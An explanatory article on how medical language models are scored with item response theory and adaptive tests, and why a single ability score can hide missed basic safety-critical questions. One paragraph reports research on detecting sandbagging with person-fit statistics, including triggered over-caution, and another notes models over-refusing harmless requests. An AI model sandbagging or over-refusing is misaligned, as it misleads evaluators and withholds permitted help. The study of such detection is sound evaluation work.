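# Language models that answer hard medical questions and miss basic safety-critical ones

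## What does it mean for a model to pass hard questions and miss basic ones?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to what a user types. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Patients ask these models medical questions, and health-care companies build them into tools for clinicians. Researchers test the models' medical knowledge largely with exams, often the same ones that medical students take, and the best models now answer nearly every question correctly on several of them.

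A high total score could hide gaps in basic knowledge. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a short adaptive exam for medical models, lists this problem among its limitations. It notes that models can fail in non-monotonic patterns, for example by "succeeding on complex items while missing basic safety-critical knowledge". A doctor with this pattern might diagnose a rare metabolic disease from laboratory results but send home a patient who is having a heart attack.

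The paper does not test this claim. Zheng and colleagues cite no source for the example, and the reference in their next sentence concerns a different problem, the scarcity of clinical trials of medical AI. Their data could have helped test the claim, since each of their 38 models answered all 2,815 questions in a Chinese exam bank whose difficulty for medical students was already known. But they report only totals for each model, with no breakdown of the questions it missed. The bank is also confidential, so other researchers would need permission to examine it. Evidence for or against the claim therefore has to come from other studies that compare models with human candidates question by question, test models on emergency cases, or examine the advice they give.

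A single slip by a single model would be enough to show that models *can* fail this way, and every test-taker misses an easy question now and then. The stronger claim, which has consequences for patients, is that models miss easy questions more often than their overall performance would predict, and that the questions they miss include some where a mistake is dangerous. Below, "non-monotonic failure" refers to the first part of this claim, the excess of misses on easy questions.

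### Basic terms

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed way of scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. Most medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice items, where the test-taker reads a short text and picks one of several options.

Zheng and colleagues give an example question. A 40-year-old man from Brazil has persistent oral thrush, a fungal infection of the mouth, and his doctor prescribes an antifungal drug. A month later he has a dry cough, night sweats and breathlessness on exertion, and a chest scan shows hazy patches across both lungs. The options are bacterial pneumonia, late-onset asthma, tuberculosis, "immunosuppression-related pneumonia" and the correct answer, *Pneumocystis jirovecii* pneumonia, a fungal lung infection that mostly strikes people with weak immune systems. The model was told to answer with only a letter, and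 it gave the right one. This shows that the model can pick out the diagnosis from a list, but not what it would have told the man if he had described his cough in his own words and asked whether to see a doctor.

The facility of an item is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. If 900 of 1,000 candidates choose the right option, the facility is 90%, and the item is easy for that group, though first-year students might do far worse on it. An item's facility can also differ between models and people, so calling an item "hard" requires saying for whom. Human difficulty here means difficulty worked out from people's answers.

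Difficulty in this sense also differs from complexity. Almost every candidate can recognise the diagnosis in some half-page case descriptions, while a one-line question about an enzyme can defeat most of them. Zheng and colleagues contrast "complex" items with "basic" knowledge, so a study that sorts items by how often people answer them correctly tests something close to their claim but not identical to it.

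In item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, ability is a single number that summarises a test-taker's performance on the same scale as item difficulty. The models calculate the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. Other things being equal, that chance falls steadily as items get harder, and a record that departs from this pattern is called "non-monotonic". Zheng and colleagues treat ability as an index of performance on one question bank under fixed conditions, and say explicitly that they do not interpret it as clinical ability.

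### Four properties that the claim runs together

The phrase "basic safety-critical knowledge" covers at least four properties of a question, and a study that measures one of them has not measured the others.

A question may be easy for people, as when nearly every medical student could say which vitamin prevents scurvy. This kind of easiness is called facility, the share of candidates who answer correctly, and only candidates' answers can establish it. Experts who label a question "easy" are predicting that share.

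An item may be basic in the curriculum, meaning that schools teach it early and build later material on it. The steps of the citric acid cycle, through which cells draw energy from food, belong to introductory biochemistry. Many doctors have forgotten them by the time they qualify, so an item can be basic in this sense and still have low facility (few test-takers answer it correctly).

Urgency is how soon a patient needs care. New back pain with numbness around the groin and buttocks and trouble passing urine may mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, so the patient needs to go to a hospital that day. The condition is uncommon, and its early signs can mislead experienced doctors.

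An item is safety-critical if acting on a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient, whether people find the item easy or hard. For example, people with rheumatoid arthritis who take methotrexate tablets normally take them once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill. A question about how often to take the tablets is therefore safety-critical, even though the patient isn't in an emergency when they ask it.

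The table sets these examples beside the *Pneumocystis* question. The entries for ease are estimates, not exam data.

| Item | Easy for people | Basic in the curriculum | Urgent | Dangerous if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin that prevents scurvy | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Steps of the citric acid cycle | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Back pain with groin numbness and trouble passing urine | Not always | No | Yes | Yes |
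| How often to take methotrexate for arthritis | Probably, for doctors | No | No | Yes |
| *Pneumocystis* pneumonia after thrush | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |

The question in the last row is urgent and dangerous, because the man is ill enough to be in hospital and the infection can be fatal without treatment. But it isn't basic, because the candidate has to infer a failing immune system from the thrush and the scan. A model that missed it would have made a dangerous mistake on a hard question, which is different from the problem Zheng and colleagues describe. A model that got it right and then told a patient to take methotrexate daily would fit their description well.

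Some recent benchmarks record how dangerous a model's errors are separately from what the model knows. *MedFailBench* (2026), a set of synthetic cases with clinician-reviewed labels, records which safety boundary the model crossed in each failure and how severe the failure was.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that every model it tested detected safety-critical recommendations from clinical guidelines more often than recommendations in general. The benchmark uses 32,155 recommendations, of which an automatic filter marked 6,632 as safety-critical. The result is evidence against the broad claim that models are weakest where mistakes do the most harm. It does not test the narrower claim that models miss safety-critical questions people find easy, because the comparison does not sort recommendations by how easy people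 find them. Detection also varied more between medical specialties for safety-critical recommendations than for the full set, so models may still be weak in some specialties despite the higher average.

### Why a high score creates the expectation

When a human doctor answers hard questions correctly, people infer that the doctor is also competent at the basics. They are usually right, because medical training builds advanced material on elementary material. The United States licensing exam has a similar order. Zheng and colleagues note that its Step 1 typically emphasises underlying mechanisms, such as disease processes and the action of drugs, while Step 2 CK gives more weight to diagnosis and management. A candidate who can work out the *Pneumocystis* case has almost certainly learned that a patient struggling to breathe needs urgent help.

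Examiners depend on this regularity. An exam of a few hundred items samples only a small part of medicine, and a pass is useful because examiners can infer from it how the candidate would do on questions that were left out. The exam is also one check among several. Before doctors practise alone, they spend years on wards, where senior colleagues can notice a trainee who does not recognise a sick patient. Doctors who pass the exam still sometimes make basic mistakes when they are tired or hurried, but the surrounding system allows for that.

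Unlike a doctor, a language model did not have to pass first-year physiology before it was trained on specialist cardiology, and no supervisor watched it on a ward. It may still know the basics. Elementary facts appear in far more textbooks and web pages than rare diseases do, which is a reason to expect a model to learn them first and best. Long experience has largely established that doctors who can answer hard questions also have basic competence, but for models this has to be tested. A model's exam score can be an accurate count of right answers and still not show that the model has basic competence.

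In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) compare models with human candidates on Spain's entrance exams for specialty training. They similarly warn against treating a model's score as evidence of competence equivalent to a person's. They add that their results neither show how models perform in the clinic nor invalidate the exams for human candidates.

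### Where scores stand in late 2026

The best models get full or nearly full marks on multiple-choice medical exams. In September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, scored 100% on MedQA, a widely used collection of medical exam questions. This was the benchmark's first perfect score, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested 12 configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which now have successors, on the January 2026 Spanish exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly, and all 12 were right on 80.7% of the 828 questions that also had complete human data. Tests with free-text answers leave more room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released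 with the model, reports a score of 64.7 out of 100 on *HealthBench Professional*, which uses real tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. The model scored 58.3 on the older and more general HealthBench, 36.6 on its Hard version and 95.5 on its Consensus version.

These last figures come from grading each reply against a list of criteria, so they are not percentages of correct answers. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus* describes HealthBench as 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria, which 262 physicians helped to write. A reply can be sound and still lose points for leaving something out. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. A score in the sixties is clearly not a failing mark. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists answers written by physicians at 43.7, though the grading may differ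 from OpenAI's, so the gap between 43.7 and 64.7 is only a rough guide.

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the score on HealthBench's Professional test rose from 51.8 to 64.7, while the score on Consensus, where models lose few points, went from 95.6 to 95.5. This could mean that the newer model is better at demanding work but still fails at some simple tasks. However, OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the strongest models, above which the remaining lost points reflect inconsistent grading more than the quality of the replies. If Consensus has reached that level, the last few lost points may not reflect any real failures, and only reading the individual replies could show whether they do.

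Composite scores make it even harder to tell whether a model misses basic questions. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, an independent ranking, had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with a score of 58. The index is a weighted average of six components: medical knowledge and office-style agent work at 25% each, reasoning over long records and use of software tools at 15% each, and avoidance of invented facts and general reasoning at 10% each. None of the six separately counts missed emergencies. The weights reflect how often each capability comes up in health-care work, so one that clinicians rarely need gets a small weight even where a failure would do great harm.

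## What does an ability score assume, and what can it hide?

Zheng and colleagues summarise each model's answers with one number, its ability, usually written θ (theta). Under the formulas of item response theory, two models can receive the same θ even if one missed only hard questions and the other missed easy ones.

### How the formulas work

The simplest formula, the Rasch model, gives the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

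P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is that chance, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and e is a constant, about 2.718. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit above b, and 88% when θ is two units above b.

The two-parameter model, which Zheng and colleagues use, adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

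The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. An item with a small a is therefore less useful for telling who is above that level and who is below. If a is 1 for every item, the formula becomes the Rasch model again.

Scoring a model this way requires values of a and b for each item. Estimating them from the answers of a large group is called calibration. Zheng and colleagues' bank comes with values estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students in their fourth or fifth year. By convention, zero on the scale is the average ability of the reference group, and one unit is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely ability varies within the group. Scoring then means using the formula and the item values to find the θ that best explains a test-taker's right and wrong answers.

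### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas above give each test-taker only one θ, so they treat everything the test measures as a single dimension. Zheng and colleagues checked this on the students' answers with factor analysis, a method that looks for the few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. The strongest dimension was 7.55 times as large as the next, which supports a single scale for students. Zheng and colleagues state that the check covers only the human data, so it doesn't show that the 38 models also differ along a single dimension.

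An ability score also assumes local independence, which means that once ability is known, getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. A model with a gap in toxicology would violate this assumption because its misses would cluster on poisoning questions. Zheng and colleagues found almost no such clustering among the students. They presented each item to the models separately, so that one question couldn't influence the next, and set the temperature, which controls how much an answer varies by chance, to zero. A gap in what a model learned during training would still produce clusters.

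The item values must also be the same for every group that takes the test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this measurement invariance and treats it as necessary for comparing populations. If it holds, a student and a language model with equal ability have the same chance of answering any given item correctly.

On at least one exam, chatbots and students with similar scores differed in which questions they got right. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. They ran each chatbot 20 times and compared chatbots with students who had similar scores on the rest of the test. One of their two methods flagged ten questions on which the groups differed.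 The chatbots did better than comparable students on four of these and worse on six. On question 7, 96.8% of students' answers were correct, compared with 66.7% of the chatbots' answers. On question 17, students were right 48.4% of the time and chatbots 97.9%. Some questions contained figures or formulas, which may account for part of the difference. The chatbot results also pool GPT-5.2 and other recent models with older ones such as GPT-4o, so they do not show how the newest models did alone.

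Item values can also shift between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated these values from models' answers and compared each language with English. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, 21.0% of items behaved significantly differently in Spanish, 26.1% in Chinese and 69.1% in Swahili. A θ from a Chinese medical exam may therefore not apply to the same questions in English.

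The last assumption, which psychometricians call monotonicity, is that abler test-takers are more likely to answer any given question correctly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, consider this generally true of language-model benchmarks. But when Zheng and colleagues warn of non-monotonic failure, they mean that a single model's success may not fall steadily as questions get harder. A model with a gap in its knowledge could fail in this way even if every question in the bank satisfied the monotonicity assumption.

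In the Rasch model, a given test-taker's chance of success always falls as difficulty rises, but in the two-parameter model a test-taker can be more likely to get the harder of two items right. For example, a test-taker with θ of 2.25 has an 81% chance of success on an easy item with difficulty −1.11 and discrimination 0.44, and a 97% chance on a harder item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.52. The values −1.11, 0.44 and 1.52 are extremes from Zheng and colleagues' bank, though such a pair would be exceptional there because most items have a discrimination close to 1. Still, the sign of non-monotonic failure is more misses than the formula predicts for those particular items, not merely a miss on the easier of the two.

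### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test has five easy items with difficulty −2 and five hard ones with difficulty +2. Model A gets all five easy items and two hard ones right. Model B gets two easy items and all five hard ones right. Both score 7 out of 10.

In the Rasch model, the best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. At a θ of about 1.69, a test-taker can expect to get 4.88 of the easy items and 2.12 of the hard ones right, for a total of 7. Both language models got 7 right, so both get this estimate. Psychometricians call the total score "sufficient" because, once it is known, the pattern of answers adds no information about ability, provided that the Rasch model is true of the test-taker. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives this as one reason for the Rasch model's special status.

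It is clearly not true of model B. At θ = 1.69, the chance of getting exactly five easy and two hard items right, as A did, is about 30%. The chance of getting two easy and five hard items right, as B did, is about two in a million. B's pattern is about 163,000 (e^12) times less likely than A's. This ratio is the same at every θ, so it cannot affect the estimate.

The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the item's discrimination instead of just counting it. Difficulty still doesn't affect the weight, so missing an easy item lowers the total exactly as much as missing a hard item with the same discrimination. If the hard items discriminate better, B even scores higher than A, as the second row of this table shows.

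| Formula and item values | θ for model A | θ for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Two-parameter, discrimination 1 for easy items and 1.5 for hard ones | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| Two-parameter, discrimination 1.5 for easy items and 1 for hard ones | 1.62 | 0.26 |
| Three-parameter, discrimination 1 and a 20% chance of guessing right | 1.19 | −2.82 |

The last row uses a formula that allows for lucky guesses. The chance of success never drops below a floor, c, however weak the test-taker:

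P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With this formula, the best explanation of B's answers is that B knows very little and guessed all five hard items correctly. Brazil's education authority scores its national secondary-school exam with a three-parameter model. Taschetto and Fileto apply the exam's official item values to language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*. So some ability scores do penalise B's pattern, but the penalty assumes that B was guessing. If B knows the hard material and has gaps in the basics, −2.82 describes B less well than 1.69 does, though no single number can describe B well.

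Zheng and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, but their formula has no term for guessing. Discriminations in their bank average 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.08, so the questions have nearly equal weights and θ is close to a rescaled percentage of right answers. The 38 models do rank in the same order by θ on the full bank as by accuracy.

Item weights are not always nearly equal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight. On tests like these, how much missing an easy item lowers a model's ability score depends heavily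 on how well that item happens to separate the models in the sample.

### Checking the pattern of answers

θ can't tell A from B, but the same item values can. Person-fit statistics measure how well one test-taker's pattern of answers matches what their estimated ability predicts.

The simplest of them counts Guttman errors. In a perfect Guttman pattern, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman, a test-taker with seven right answers got the seven easiest items right. An error is any pair of items in which the test-taker got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. Model A has none. Model B missed three easy items and got five hard ones right, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 errors, the most that a score of 7 allows on this test.

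The lz statistic uses probabilities instead of ranks. It takes the log-likelihood of the observed pattern, subtracts the value expected at the estimated θ, and divides by the standard deviation. An ordinary test-taker should score near zero, and a large negative value means the pattern is improbable. In the example, A gets 0.37 and B gets −8.76. If the statistic followed a standard normal distribution, only about 5% of ordinary test-takers would fall below −1.64. In practice the distribution is not quite normal, because researchers have to estimate ability and tests have a limited number of items. *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024) develops corrections for this. With ten items, −8.76 is not an exact measure of how unusual B's pattern is, but no plausible correction would make it look ordinary.

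Researchers have applied person fit to language models, mostly to catch students who use them to cheat. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the chemistry test described above and 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam. They ran each chatbot 20 times and computed four person-fit statistics based on Guttman patterns. On both exams and all four statistics, the chatbots' answers followed the human order of difficulty significantly less closely than students' answers did.

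This is direct evidence that a model can miss questions people find easier while answering ones they find harder. However, the study's very small p-values overstate the evidence, because 20 runs of one model are not 20 independent test-takers. The researchers also counted skipped questions as wrong. All three models now have successors.

An earlier study of general chemistry exams reported more extreme cases. According to Florida State University, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard question right when it repeated an exam. The study, *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, found that ability and outfit, a common fit statistic, were not enough on their own to identify ChatGPT easily.

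Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used lz to detect sandbagging, where a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. They instructed models to be extremely cautious either throughout a benchmark of harmful requests or only on some of its items. They set their cutoff to flag 10% of models given no such instruction. It flagged 90% of runs where the caution applied to one category of harm and 97% where a trigger phrase set it off, but only 35% of runs where it applied everywhere. Caution applied everywhere looks like a different level of ability, so the answers still fit the expected pattern. Because the cutoff flags 10% of ordinary models by design, the result does not show how many of them have real gaps.

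Person-fit statistics could also miss a few dangerous gaps on a long test. Take a model with θ of 2.25 on a bank of 2,815 items, all with discrimination 1 and most with difficulty near zero. Suppose ten of its misses fall on questions about fatal drug doses, with difficulty −1.11, instead of on average items. Its lz drops by only about 0.3, because the other items add so much ordinary variation.

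*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps the item values fixed and estimates each model's ability separately on each chosen subset of items, which shows where a model does better or worse than its overall level. Doing this for safety-critical items could reveal a weakness that a single θ hides, as long as the subset has enough items for a reliable estimate.

### Why an adaptive test skips the easy items

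A computerized adaptive test uses θ to choose the questions as well as to score them. In Zheng and colleagues' version, the program picks the first question at random. After each answer, it updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level. It stops when the standard error, the expected size of the error in the estimate, is 0.3 or less.

In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. Information is highest when P is 50%, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. OpenAI's o1, the top model in the study, had a θ of 2.25 on the full bank. For o1, an item with discrimination 1 and the bank's lowest difficulty, −1.11, carries information of 0.032. An item with the same discrimination and the highest difficulty, 1.44, carries 0.213, more than six times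 as much. The predicted probability that o1 answers the easy item correctly is already 97%, so the program would gain little by asking it.

The better a model does, the less likely it is to be given basic questions. A wrong answer to an easy question would lower θ, but the test mostly leaves such questions out, so θ can't reflect that the model would have missed them. In *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, which gave two early chatbots an adaptive vocabulary test, Klein and Kovacs (2024) note that correct answers to difficult items can also "compensate" for failing easy ones. An early mistake on an easy word leads to easier questions for a while, but later success on hard words brings the estimate back up.

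Zheng and colleagues' test is very efficient for its intended purpose. Each model answered both the full bank and the adaptive test, which used 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank. The average time per model fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. The two sets of θ estimates had a correlation of 0.988.

The agreement is closer than the test's precision would suggest. With a standard error of about 0.3, roughly a third of the estimates should miss the full-bank value by more than 0.3, yet all 38 fall within 0.27 of it. The paper reports that the short test ranked all 38 models in exactly the right order, and attributes this to clear gaps between groups of models. But neighbours within a group often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, so chance should have swapped some of them. The correlation is still good evidence that a short test can separate strong models from weak ones, but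 the perfect ranking needs replication.

The o1 model took 73 items, about twice the average, because the bank has few questions hard enough for it. It got 66 right. On the full bank its accuracy was 90.69%, so it missed about 262 questions. Zheng and colleagues do not report which ones. θ would be almost the same whether they were all obscure or dozens were questions that most students could answer correctly.

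Even a list of the missed questions would be of limited use for finding gaps in basic knowledge, because the bank contains hardly any very easy or very hard items. The standard deviation of difficulty is 0.20, compared with 1 for student ability. An average student has about a 50% chance of answering a typical item correctly. On the easiest item, that chance is about 75% if the discrimination is 1, and 84% if it is 1.52, the highest in the bank. The bank therefore probably lacks questions that nearly every student gets right, which come closest to testing "basic knowledge". Their absence would make sense in an exam meant to rank students, since a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help distinguish between them.

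Zheng and colleagues also simulated 3,600 test-takers to choose the stopping rule. They generated the answers from the two-parameter formula, so every simulated test-taker followed the expected pattern, apart from random variation. The simulation therefore shows how precise the test is when its assumptions hold, but not how well it works for a test-taker with a gap in its basic knowledge.

### The case for using one number anyway

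Zheng and colleagues treat θ only as an index of performance on one item bank, which is enough for ranking models and for noticing when a new version gets worse. They recommend separate safety evaluations before any clinical use, and suggest that future adaptive tests include a set of items that every model must pass.

They also checked that the index reflects more than skill at multiple choice. They gave 34 of the models 141 open-ended medical questions, and two language models graded the written answers. The scores correlated with θ from the adaptive test at 0.829 with one grader and 0.831 with the other, so θ does predict how well a model answers open-ended medical questions. But the models ranged from one with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the leading systems of the time, and almost any two tests of medical knowledge would agree fairly well across such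 a wide range. The correlation is much weaker evidence about differences among the best models, and it doesn't show which questions they miss.

A single index also makes more sense if models that do well on one set of questions tend to do well on others. Psychometricians call this tendency a general factor. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested for one in MMLU's subjects, with models as the test-takers. The strongest dimension was 7.12 times as large as the second in college medicine and 6.09 times as large in clinical knowledge. These ratios are close to the 7.55 that Zheng and colleagues found among students. In abstract algebra the ratio was only 1.71. These analyses of models used probabilities, and right-or-wrong scoring can give a weaker factor. In conceptual physics, the ratio was 4.01 with probabilities and 2.20 with right-or-wrong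 scoring.

A general factor of medical knowledge might not account for safe behaviour. On Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks, a single factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three factors together explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model's average score across the benchmarks could rise while the model became less useful.

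A strong general factor can summarise how models differ very well and still leave out safety-critical gaps that they all share. Factor analysis works on the differences between test-takers, so a question that every model misses contributes nothing to any factor. Researchers often remove such questions before the analysis, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did.

### Difficulty measured on people or on models

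Zheng and colleagues based their item difficulties on students' answers. Most studies that apply item response theory to language models use the models' own answers instead, often because no human data exist. The formulas are the same, but an "easy" item is then one that most models get right.

Two questions can be in one order of difficulty for people and the reverse order for chatbots. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry data, question 7 is much easier than question 17 for students but much harder for chatbots. A chatbot that missed question 7 and got question 17 right would have a Guttman error on the human scale but not on the chatbot scale.

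Several comparisons suggest that difficulty for models often differs from difficulty for people. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, difficulty estimated from 35 models had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared people's answers with the probabilities that 18 models gave to the right options. The correlations were mostly weak, and on some fourth-grade history questions certain models were more confident when the question was harder for children. Zheng and colleagues cite a higher correlation, above 0.8, but it compares difficulty for models with experts' predictions of difficulty rather than with people's answers.

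Calibrating items on models is also difficult in practice because there are few models and many items. Zhou and colleagues estimated the properties of 41,871 items from the answers of 12 models, whereas Zheng and colleagues' bank had more than 40,000 students for 2,815 items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested common estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item values, particularly when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Statistical safeguards help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and found that, on one benchmark, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. This rose to 68% after they added a constraint against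 extreme values.

The estimates are least reliable for easy items. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains why this happens with models that stand in for students. If nearly all of them get an item right, their answers can't show whether it is fairly easy or extremely easy, so the range of difficulty looks narrower than it is for people. This problem is severe for the leading models. Zhou and colleagues found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0 on their scale, while the top models had abilities well above 3.0, so nearly every question in the benchmarks was easy for those models.

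Calibrating question difficulty on models' answers is still better for ranking models efficiently or detecting when a company has quietly replaced one model with another, because both tasks compare models with each other. It is unsuited to finding gaps in basic knowledge. Suppose 90% of models wrongly said that arthritis patients should take methotrexate every day. The question would rank as very hard on a scale built from models' answers, and a model that missed it would look normal on every person-fit statistic. The error would stand out on a scale built from doctors' answers, because most doctors would probably answer the question correctly.

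## When is a missed easy question only chance or a faulty test?

Even on a difficulty scale built from people's answers, a model may miss an easy question for reasons other than a gap in its knowledge. It may have made a one-off error, or the answer key may be wrong. It may also have memorised some of the hard questions, which would make its ordinary misses on easy ones look strange. A study that claims a real gap should therefore ask the question more than once and in different words, have clinicians check the key, and prefer questions that were not public when the developer trained the model.

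### Reversals that chance produces

Suppose a model answers 97% of easy items and 70% of hard items correctly, and its misses fall at random within each group. For any pair of one easy and one hard item, the chance that it misses the easy item and answers the hard one correctly (a Guttman error, or reversal) is 0.03 × 0.70, or 2.1%. A test with 100 easy and 100 hard items contains 10,000 such pairs, so about 210 of them will be reversals, even though the model is better at easy items.

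All 210 reversals come from about three missed easy items, each paired with the 70 hard items that the model got right. Counting reversals can make three mistakes look like 210 separate pieces of evidence. A few misses aren't unusual, since a model with a 97% success rate has less than a 5% chance of getting all 100 easy items right.

Evidence of non-monotonic failure has to come from the number of easy items a model misses. If the formula predicts three misses in 100, a model will make seven or more by chance about 3% of the time. Seven misses would be suspicious if researchers had picked that one model in advance. But Zheng and colleagues tested 38 models, and if the formula predicted three misses for each, about one of them would make seven or more by chance.

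### Asking the same question again

If a model has a 3% chance of missing a question each time it answers, the chance that it misses the question three times in a row is about 1 in 37,000. Repeated failure on one item is therefore much stronger evidence against chance than many reversals from a single run. The value of repeating a question depends on how much the model's answers vary.

Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, gave 60 multiple-choice questions in anesthesiology to five models, 100 times each. ChatGPT-4o, o1-preview and Grok-2 gave varying answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 were consistent. Repeating a question 100 times can show whether a miss by one of the first three models is a rare slip or its usual answer, but adds little for the other two. A consistent model may still have missed a question because of a quirk in its wording, so researchers also need to test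 it on reworded or similar questions.

Buhl also compared the models with clinical fellows, doctors in advanced specialist training, who averaged 57%. Three models' accuracy on each item correlated weakly with the fellows' accuracy, at 0.28 to 0.29, while the two highest-scoring models showed no correlation. This suggests that the models' misses had little to do with what the fellows found hard. But with 60 items, a correlation of 0.28 is barely distinguishable from zero, so the difference between the two groups of models could be due to chance.

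A model can get a similar total score each time it takes a test while changing many of its answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335 questions five times and got between 201 and 208 right, but it changed its answer on 21% to 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but newer models still vary. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking in the medical laboratory professional title examination*, ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking took each of four exam papers three times. Agreement between rounds was 0.75 to 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

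In *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education*, Falcon H1 gave the same wrong answers in every run, while Mistral Medium passed some runs and failed others. A single run of each could have produced similar lists of missed questions, but only Falcon H1's list would be evidence of stable gaps.

A model that repeatedly misses a question in one language may answer it correctly in another. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* includes a question about how much fluid to use to flush in a dose of epinephrine (adrenaline) when resuscitating a newborn. DeepSeek got it wrong in all three English runs and right in all three Chinese runs. ChatGPT got it right in every English run and wrong in two of three Chinese runs. Neither model simply lacked the fact, but each would have been unreliable for a clinician using the language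 in which it failed. These are repeated failures on a safety-critical question, but they don't show that people find the question easy.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key makes a correct answer look like a mistake, and such errors account for a larger share of apparent mistakes as models improve. If three of 100 easy questions have wrong keys, a model that knows the right answer to 99% of the questions will appear to miss about four, but it will have answered three of those four correctly.

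Data on how human candidates scored give some protection against a wrong answer key. If examiners used the same wrong key, most candidates would also have lost the mark, and the question would look hard. The data don't help if the error was made later, when someone copied the exam into a benchmark.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of the benchmark is faulty because of wrong answer keys, unclear wording or answer options that don't include exactly one right answer. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and 33 had a wrong key. Many of the wrong keys were on relatively simple questions, such as which description fits a pandemic, and Gema and colleagues suspect that these errors arose when software extracted the questions from a textbook. Subjects closer to patient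 care had far fewer faulty questions, with 4% in college medicine and 1% each in clinical knowledge and professional medicine.

For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google had at least three US physicians answer each of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set and judge whether the official answer was correct. By unanimous vote, 3.8% of questions lacked necessary information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. Removing faulty questions raised the accuracy of Google's Med-Gemini only from 91.1% to 91.8%, so most of its mistakes were on sound questions.

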